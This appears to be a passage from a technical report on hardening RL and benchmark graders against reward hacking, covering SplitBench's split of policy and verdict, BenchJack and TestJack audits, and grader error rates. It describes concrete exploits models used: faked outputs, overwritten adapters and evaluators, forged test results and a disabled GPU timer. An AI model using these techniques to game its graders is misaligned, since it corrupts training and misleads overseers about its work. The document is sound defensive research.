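| Harbor, separate verifier | Fresh container with the declared files | No | No |
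| Harbor with its Worker | Unprivileged user in the verifier's container | Partly, or up to the author | Partly, or up to the author |
| SplitBench | Fresh container for each case, verdict elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

A competing system's designers made these ratings, which cover what each framework enforces. A careful task author could write a sound check in several of the other frameworks. Unlike Harbor's Worker, SplitBench doesn't leave the split to each task's author.

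A few benchmarks had already moved the comparison outside the test environment for their own tasks. MirrorCode, in which models rebuild a program from its behaviour, compares outputs outside the containers that run the policy's code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a grader that recomputes results on hidden data outside the sandbox. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the visible checker, noticed that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible numbers. The checker passed the submission, but the recomputation exposed it.

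Thaman also hardened the benchmark's environments with strict formats, protected files, checks on each step and less file access. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. The result supports the general approach but doesn't isolate the effect of moving the verdict.

When a model grades against a written rubric, the harness designer also has to decide where to keep the rubric. Heiner and colleagues copy it into the policy's container only after the policy's turn ends. This hides the rubric while the policy works, but after that the rubric is safe only if every process the policy left behind has been stopped.

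### Converting two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE 1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed it, with revisions until the reviewer approved. The main rule was to keep the original tests and assertions. The median task took just under two hours and cost about $10 at public prices, and all 180 cost about $3,000. These figures exclude the coordinating agents and the rework that followed changes to the conversion rules.

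The review was essential, because the reviewer found something to fix in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67. Moving a benchmark to this design takes few resources, but the first draft of the new grader is likely to contain mistakes.

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 do not fit the design. Five need special privileges or system folders, four set a speed target, three require a running process, and two put their results where SplitBench could not capture them. The other eight did not convert for practical reasons, such as the size of their files or a reference solution that failed its own tests.

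To check that the new graders agreed with the old ones, the researchers had two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt the tasks and then ran both graders on the same files. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 came from test files that the policy had changed or added. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes, and in the last, the submission's result depended on timing.

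The 98.7% figure excludes seven comparisons because two conversions wrongly rejected files that contained symbolic links. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%. It also excludes five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't include, such as a running server.

The models passed about as many tasks with SplitBench as with the original graders. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 of the 180 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both runs with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. Some loss would be unsurprising, since SplitBench turns off the provider's web search and discards software installed outside the captured folders.

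### Attacks on the converted tasks

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks, each tailored to a task. The original graders, which were already in use, accepted 230 of them, more than half. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected its attacks.

A second campaign tested the finished conversions by instructing Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. The model made two attempts per task, the first with only a description of SplitBench's design and the second with the task's adapter and the oracle's code as well. It did not have the hidden data in either attempt.

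| | Design only | Design and grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's own safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
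| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |

Of the 64 passes, 47 exploited tests that were already too loose. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in a dataset, and its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Two image-rendering tasks accepted a one-pixel picture. When the researchers ran the original graders on these 47 passes, 40 passed there too. Moving the verdict out of the test environment can't fix such tests, because the oracle applies the same loose rule.

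The review had missed both conversion errors. One conversion never graded the server its task asked for. In the other, chess-best-move, a comment in the oracle's code contained the expected answer, and the attacker read it. Grading code is safe to publish only if all the answers are in the hidden data.

The same attacker also targeted the original graders, but its safeguards interfered with 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 it completed, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. With so many attempts missing, these results are only an illustration and can't be used as a success rate.

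Houlamy and colleagues evaluated their own system and barred some kinds of attack. The attacking model was not allowed to try to escape its container, attack the relay, the proxy or the host, send data to outside services, or raise its privileges. The researchers added this rule because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working, and they reviewed the code of the off-limits components separately. Raising privileges inside the container should gain the attacker nothing, since the design already assumes the container is compromised. But the finding of no flaws does not show how well the relay, the proxy or Docker's settings would withstand attack.

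Opus 5.5 also wrote, reviewed and attacked the conversions, so the attacker may have shared the blind spots of the agents that wrote the graders. If the 307 completed attempts were independent, they could have missed a flaw that worked about 1% of the time, and a training run would make far more attempts. The result is good evidence that the split removes the easy routes, and testing by outsiders with other models and fewer restrictions could make that evidence much stronger.

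### Three submissions that took over the adapter

The three faked implementations show what a forger can still do without access to the expected answers. The adapter has to load the submitted code to run it, so the code runs inside the adapter's process.

In one DeepSWE task, the policy had to add rolling-window statistics to the data library Narwhals. The submission forwarded the tests' calls to pandas, another library that already computes these statistics. In a Terminal-Bench task, the policy had to make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The submission left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection if it found a line break in the input.

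The third task, also from DeepSWE, concerned the networking library kcp-go. The submission prevented the tests from running and wrote the whole observation itself. The expected outcomes were events such as an error or a blocked call, which anyone could work out from the task and the oracle's code. In the guessing formula, every *p*ᵢ was close to 1, even though the submission never read the hidden data.

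In each case the oracle received the expected values and could not check how the submission had produced them. An ABS interpreter that used Python to evaluate its slices would also return "ace". The original graders reject all three submissions, but only because the takeovers target an adapter that the original tests don't have. Code loaded into an original test program could report a pass without producing any correct values.

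Where a task allows it, running the submission as a separate program under a restricted account would protect the adapter from replacement. The submission could still call pandas, which requires no access to the adapter. Ruling that out would require a stricter test, such as one that checks whether the new code works without pandas. The takeover code is easy to find because SplitBench stores every submission.

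### Where the split does not reach

SplitBench makes an exception to its own rule for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Most DeepSWE tasks include them, sometimes thousands. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the oracle accepts the pass or fail that the benchmark's own test runner reports for these tests, and a submission can forge those reports. It can't pass by forgery alone, because the tests of the new feature still compare values, but it could add the feature, break something else and hide the failure.

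Houlamy and colleagues thought that converting every regression test would take a lot of work and add little, since these tests cover behaviour that the task doesn't involve changing. Leaving them unconverted is reasonable for a benchmark but riskier in training, because a policy that learns to fake the regression results no longer has to keep the rest of the program working.

Like Harbor's separate verifier, SplitBench can't grade running services, because captured files do not include processes. It also can't grade tasks that depend on file ownership, need a network during grading, or require a particular method of computation.

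Speed targets are hard to grade because the submission controls everything in its environment that could measure time. In one of the timing tricks METR reported, o3 switched off the call that makes the timer wait for a graphics processor to finish.

A clock outside the submission's reach avoids this. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) inserts model-written graphics code into a complete system that serves a language model. A client in a separate process measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. If the code hides work in another thread, that work must either finish before the response and add to the measured time, or leave the output wrong. The benchmark also tests the served model's accuracy, because reusing results stored from earlier calls would soon cause errors.

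This approach could extend to a design like SplitBench, whose trusted side has its own clock. But the measurement would include the time spent passing messages and starting programs, so it suits large speed-ups better than small ones. As on KernelBench, a separate process is only as safe as the permissions around it.

The last remaining weakness is published answers, which no arrangement of containers can protect against. Twelve of the attacker's passes used only answers that it remembered or found online. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, looking up solutions on the internet is the most common form of reward hacking on that benchmark. Its maintainers now require a record of every passing attempt and give zero to any that hacked the reward. Keeping the oracle secret is only effective if the task author also keeps the test inputs unpublished or generates new ones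 for each run.

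## Auditing the grader with attacks and honest solutions

SplitBench's reviewing agent approved a grader whose code had the expected answer in a comment, so a sound design can still produce a faulty grader. Before relying on a finished grader, its author should run it on submissions whose correct verdicts they already know. These need to include both attacks and honest work, since a grader that failed every submission would resist every attack.

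### Submissions with known verdicts

Each submission should go through the whole pipeline, from the handoff to the reward file, because many routes in the inventory lie outside the scoring code.

1. An empty submission must fail. Under the checklist that Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack, a task that gives it any score above zero has a flaw in its logic.
2. The reference solution must pass, and keep passing on repeated runs, since a test that depends on timing may fail only occasionally.
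3. Honest solutions that differ from the reference must pass. Some should do unusual but legitimate things, such as editing `pyproject.toml` or adding a `conftest.py` for their own tests.
4. Plausible wrong solutions must fail.
5. Submissions that crash, hang or print enormous output must fail, while a fault in the harness's own infrastructure should produce no verdict.
6. A submission that leaves the task unsolved and tampers with the grader must fail, whichever route it uses.

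Plausible wrong solutions take some effort to find. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for patches that pass a task's tests without solving it, then compared each passing patch with the reference on 6 to 12 more inputs. The comparison is necessary because a model that cannot see the reference may write a correct fix by accident. When Rajan hid the reference, 31% of the passing "exploits" matched it.

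For tasks graded on data files, Rajan damaged the reference outputs in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five of 40 graders for scientific tasks accepted a clearly wrong output. One of the five checked only the row count and the minimum value in each table.

The tampering attempts can be harmless. Many need only leave a marker file, which shows whether the grader ran something it should have ignored.

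| Route | Tampering attempt | Required outcome, besides a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test configuration | A file in a subfolder that tries to report every test as passed | The reported results do not change |
| Build and install scripts | A build script that tries to edit a test | The test file does not change |
| Imports and start-up files | A package initialiser that ends the process with a success code | The grader counts the missing results as failures |
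| Executables found by name | A replacement for a tool the grader calls | No marker file |
| Git configuration and hooks | A hook, and an ignore rule that hides a changed file | No marker file, and the hidden change appears in the diff |
| Parsers | An expression where the grader expects plain data | The grader rejects it without evaluating it |
| Result files and logs | A top score written in advance, and a printed line that claims a pass | Neither affects the reward |
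| Links in the output folder | A link to a dummy answer file | The grader refuses to follow it |

A failing verdict proves little if the attack was broken, so the author should also run each attack against a deliberately weakened copy of the grader, where it ought to pass. In Rajan's pipeline, for example, a script for rechecking exploits dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code, then ran the tests anyway without raising an error. None of the 25 verified exploit patches applied cleanly by that method, so the script wasn't testing the exploits that had been verified.

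### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Attacks written from an inventory cover only the routes the inventory's author thought of. The next step is to give a coding agent the grader's source code and ask it to get the highest score it can without doing the task. BenchJack, released in May 2026, does this for entire benchmarks.

Its search follows eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents. Four concern authority and trust:

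- The policy and the evaluator share an environment.
- The evaluator executes text that the policy controls.
- The evaluator trusts the output of untrusted code.
- The policy has permissions that the task doesn't require.

The others concern the answers and the checks:

- The policy can reach the reference answers.
- A model that acts as judge can mistake the policy's answer for instructions.
- The scorer matches text too loosely.
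- The scoring logic has gaps, such as an error that does not count as a failure.

An audit has three stages. The agent first finds the official entry point, the scoring functions and every place where the policy's data enters the evaluator. It then scans the code for each class of flaw, recording each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs the benchmark with it, and revises it until the score stops improving. The exploit may use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. It may not change the benchmark's code beforehand, use memorised answers or rely on operator error.

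BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits got near-perfect scores, while the AgentBench exploit passed only the database tasks, about a third of the total. The ten exploits are firmer evidence than the 219 flaws, because the agent identified many of the flaws by reading the code and never exploited them. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one benchmark-wide flaw could matter more than dozens of single-task flaws.

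### Patching compared with redesign

Wang and colleagues then gave a coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws for each benchmark and had it patch the benchmark. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new exploits for all ten.

| Benchmark | Passed by the original exploit | Passed by a new exploit after patching |
|---|---|---|
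| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |

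On SkillsBench, the patched grader deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the new exploit padded its files with comments. The Terminal-Bench patch put a secret random marker before and after the test output so the grader would ignore anything outside the markers. But the policy had root in the same container, so it could replace the shell that ran the tests and put forged results between the markers. Both patches left the policy's access unchanged and only changed how an exploit had to use it.

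Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the data the grader reads comes from a different account, process or container than the policy's. They reached this conclusion after seeing the results. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is a partial exception, because the policy could reconstruct the private answers from public data even after the patch moved them out of the policy's container.

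They next ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. They left out the other six benchmarks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether more rounds would have made a shared container secure. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' repair loop, where, without separation, published exploits still succeeded in most attempts.

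A patch is enough when the fault is one bad decision in a grader that is otherwise separate from the policy's code, such as passing a string to `eval` or treating an empty list of results as a pass. If a second attack succeeds through the same access as the first, the grader's author should move the boundary instead of blocking another file name.

Newer benchmarks seem to have improved in this respect. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1 on 62 tasks, and every attack on the test runner, the reward file or the handed-over files failed. The only attack that succeeded was a Lean proof that switched off the kernel's check. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a strong guarantee because there was only one attempt per task.

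BenchJack reports its patching results as hack rates, which don't measure how much honest work the patched graders would reject. The SWE-bench Verified patch rejects any submission that edits `pyproject.toml` or `setup.cfg`, and some legitimate fixes require editing those files.

### TestJack's audit of passing submissions

A grader can also pass unsolved work because its tests check too little. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) looks for such cases among submissions that have already passed. Its system adds tests to a benchmark's evaluator as it finds behaviour the existing tests miss.

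In one of their examples, from the ABS slicing task, the policy had to support assignment to a stepped slice, so `a[::-1] = a` should reverse an array. A passing submission overwrote the array while still reading from it, which would turn [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 1]. The official tests missed this because they only assigned from a separate array.

For each passing submission, TestJack works as follows:

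1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the repository, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one unchanged.
2. It breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and looks for any that the submission may violate.
3. It writes a test for each suspected violation. The test must pass on the reference and fail on the submission.
4. A second agent compares the test with the instructions alone, and rejects it if it demands something they do not ask for.

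A submission that fails an accepted test loses its pass. Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejection rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing submissions. On DeepSWE, the rate was 43.5%.

Auditing every submission is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also built a lighter version that audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks it cost $4,037, which was 84.6% less than the full audit. It rejected 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, but only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. The full audit had accepted the remaining submissions, roughly 950 in all.

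These error rates measure one version of TestJack against the other. Yao and colleagues don't compare the full audit with human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. Rajan's results suggest the rate may be high. Of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two models screened these differences, and after a stricter review Rajan confirmed only 12 patches as wrong (0.9% of the 1,344). The two studies used different submissions, and Rajan's figure is a lower bound, but much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably comes from how they decide whether a difference is a mistake.

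Vague instructions make that decision hard. In another DeepSWE task, a monitoring program had to report that a server had recovered after a set number of successful checks. The instructions didn't specify whether the report should include the completed count or a counter already reset to zero. The reference solution reset the counter first, and a test based on that choice failed all seven submissions. TestJack doesn't penalize a submission for missing an unstated requirement if most models also miss it. By this rule, it found vague instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The rule is imperfect, since models can share a misreading or skip a clear requirement that no test rewards.

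The light version's first step adds tests based only on the task, before looking at any submissions. This step found just 13.4% of the full audit's rejections. The author of a new grader should therefore collect some real attempts and inspect the ones that pass, as well as trying to anticipate mistakes.

### Unsolved work that passes and honest work that fails

An audit should report two error rates together. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong submissions the grader accepts and the false-negative rate as the share of correct submissions it rejects. In the invented example below, two graders receive the same 100 submissions, of which 40 solve the task and 60 do not.

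| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and passed | 39 | 28 |
| Solved but failed | 1 | 12 |
| Unsolved but passed | 12 | 3 |
| Unsolved and failed | 48 | 57 |
| False-positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 3/60 = 5% |
| False-negative rate | 1/40 = 2.5% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Reported success rate | 51% | 31% |

The true success rate is 40%, so the lenient grader overstates it and the strict grader understates it by similar amounts. An audit that counted only successful attacks would strongly favour the strict grader, even though that grader gives more wrong verdicts than the lenient one (15 compared with 13).

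The published figures have different denominators. TestJack's 34.4% is a share of passes, while BenchJack's percentages are shares of tasks. For comparison with TestJack, the lenient grader's figure is 12/51, or 24%, not 20%.

Attempts to make a grader stricter often cause it to reject correct solutions. Rajan had a model write 111 tests to block known exploits and ran them on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. In a separate run without this check, a model judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions.

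Running every new test on the reference solution catches the worst of these mistakes, but the monitoring test accepted its reference solution and still rejected defensible work. Honest solutions by other authors can catch that kind of mistake, and the grader's author should rerun them all after every security fix.

### How each error affects training

Because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, the useful signal is the difference between the average reward for solved and unsolved work. If FP and FN are the two error rates, solved work earns 1 − FN on average and unsolved work earns FP, which makes the difference

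*J* = 1 − FP − FN

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, shows that random errors scale the training signal by *J*. The lenient grader has a *J* of 0.775, and the strict one has a *J* of 0.65. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) interprets *J* as a measure of how far a grader's decisions are from random guessing. The policy learns nothing when *J* is zero and learns to do worse when *J* is negative.

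The formula assumes that errors are random within each kind of work, but a strict grader's errors usually aren't. If it rejects every patch that edits `pyproject.toml`, the policy can learn to avoid that file even when a good solution needs it. False rejections may also be most common on problems where correct solutions are rarest. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

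Suppose a group of eight attempts at a hard task contains one honest solution, one working exploit and six failures. A sound grader rewards only the honest solution. A grader that rejects both the honest solution and the exploit gives all eight attempts zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A grader that rejects the honest solution but accepts the exploit is the worst of the three, because it reinforces the exploit and scores the honest solution the same as the failures.

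A grader that accepts all honest work must also reject wrong solutions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two training runs in which different models graded code. Both graders accepted most correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The policy trained with the smaller grader peaked at a validation reward of 0.704, against 0.871 for the other, though one run per grader is too few to establish that precision caused the difference.

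False positives do the most damage when the policy can produce them at will. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training on a test suite that accepts some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on a stricter held-out measure changed by only 0.20. They contrast this with an experiment in which the policy, a small open-weight model called Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. It ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of problems.

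This is why *J* alone is not enough to choose between the two graders in the table. If the lenient grader's 12 false passes are unrelated mistakes, it may be the better choice for training, but if they all come from one trick that any submission can use, *J* will fall as the policy learns the trick. A grader's author can tolerate a few random errors of either kind, but before training starts, they should fix any flaw that lets a tampering attempt pass.

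### What a failed attack can establish

The number of exploits an audit finds depends on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, Rajan found wrong patches that passed on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With Sonnet 5.5, the rate on the same tasks was 57.8%. Three runs with Sonnet 5.5 gave almost identical rates, but each found exploits on some tasks that the others missed, and together they covered 35 of the 49.

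The number of attempts matters just as much, because a typical audit makes far fewer than training will. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of finding and using an exploit. An audit of three attempts would reveal it only 14% of the time, whereas a training run that samples 64 attempts at the task would hit it 96% of the time.

Different methods also find different faults. In Rajan's study of scientific graders, an attacking agent had up to an hour per task, and its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished. But the graders for four of those tasks accepted deliberately damaged outputs. The agent had looked for shortcuts, whereas the damaged outputs tested how much error each grader would tolerate.

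An audit report should name the attacking model and list what it could read, how many attempts it made per task and how often it refused. A refusal counts as a missing result, not a success for the grader. Auditors should repeat the audit when the grader changes or a stronger attacker becomes available.

Even an unchanged grader can become less reliable during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Anyone running a long training job should keep inspecting a sample of the policy's passing submissions, since the policy may become better at finding exploits than the model that audited the grader.
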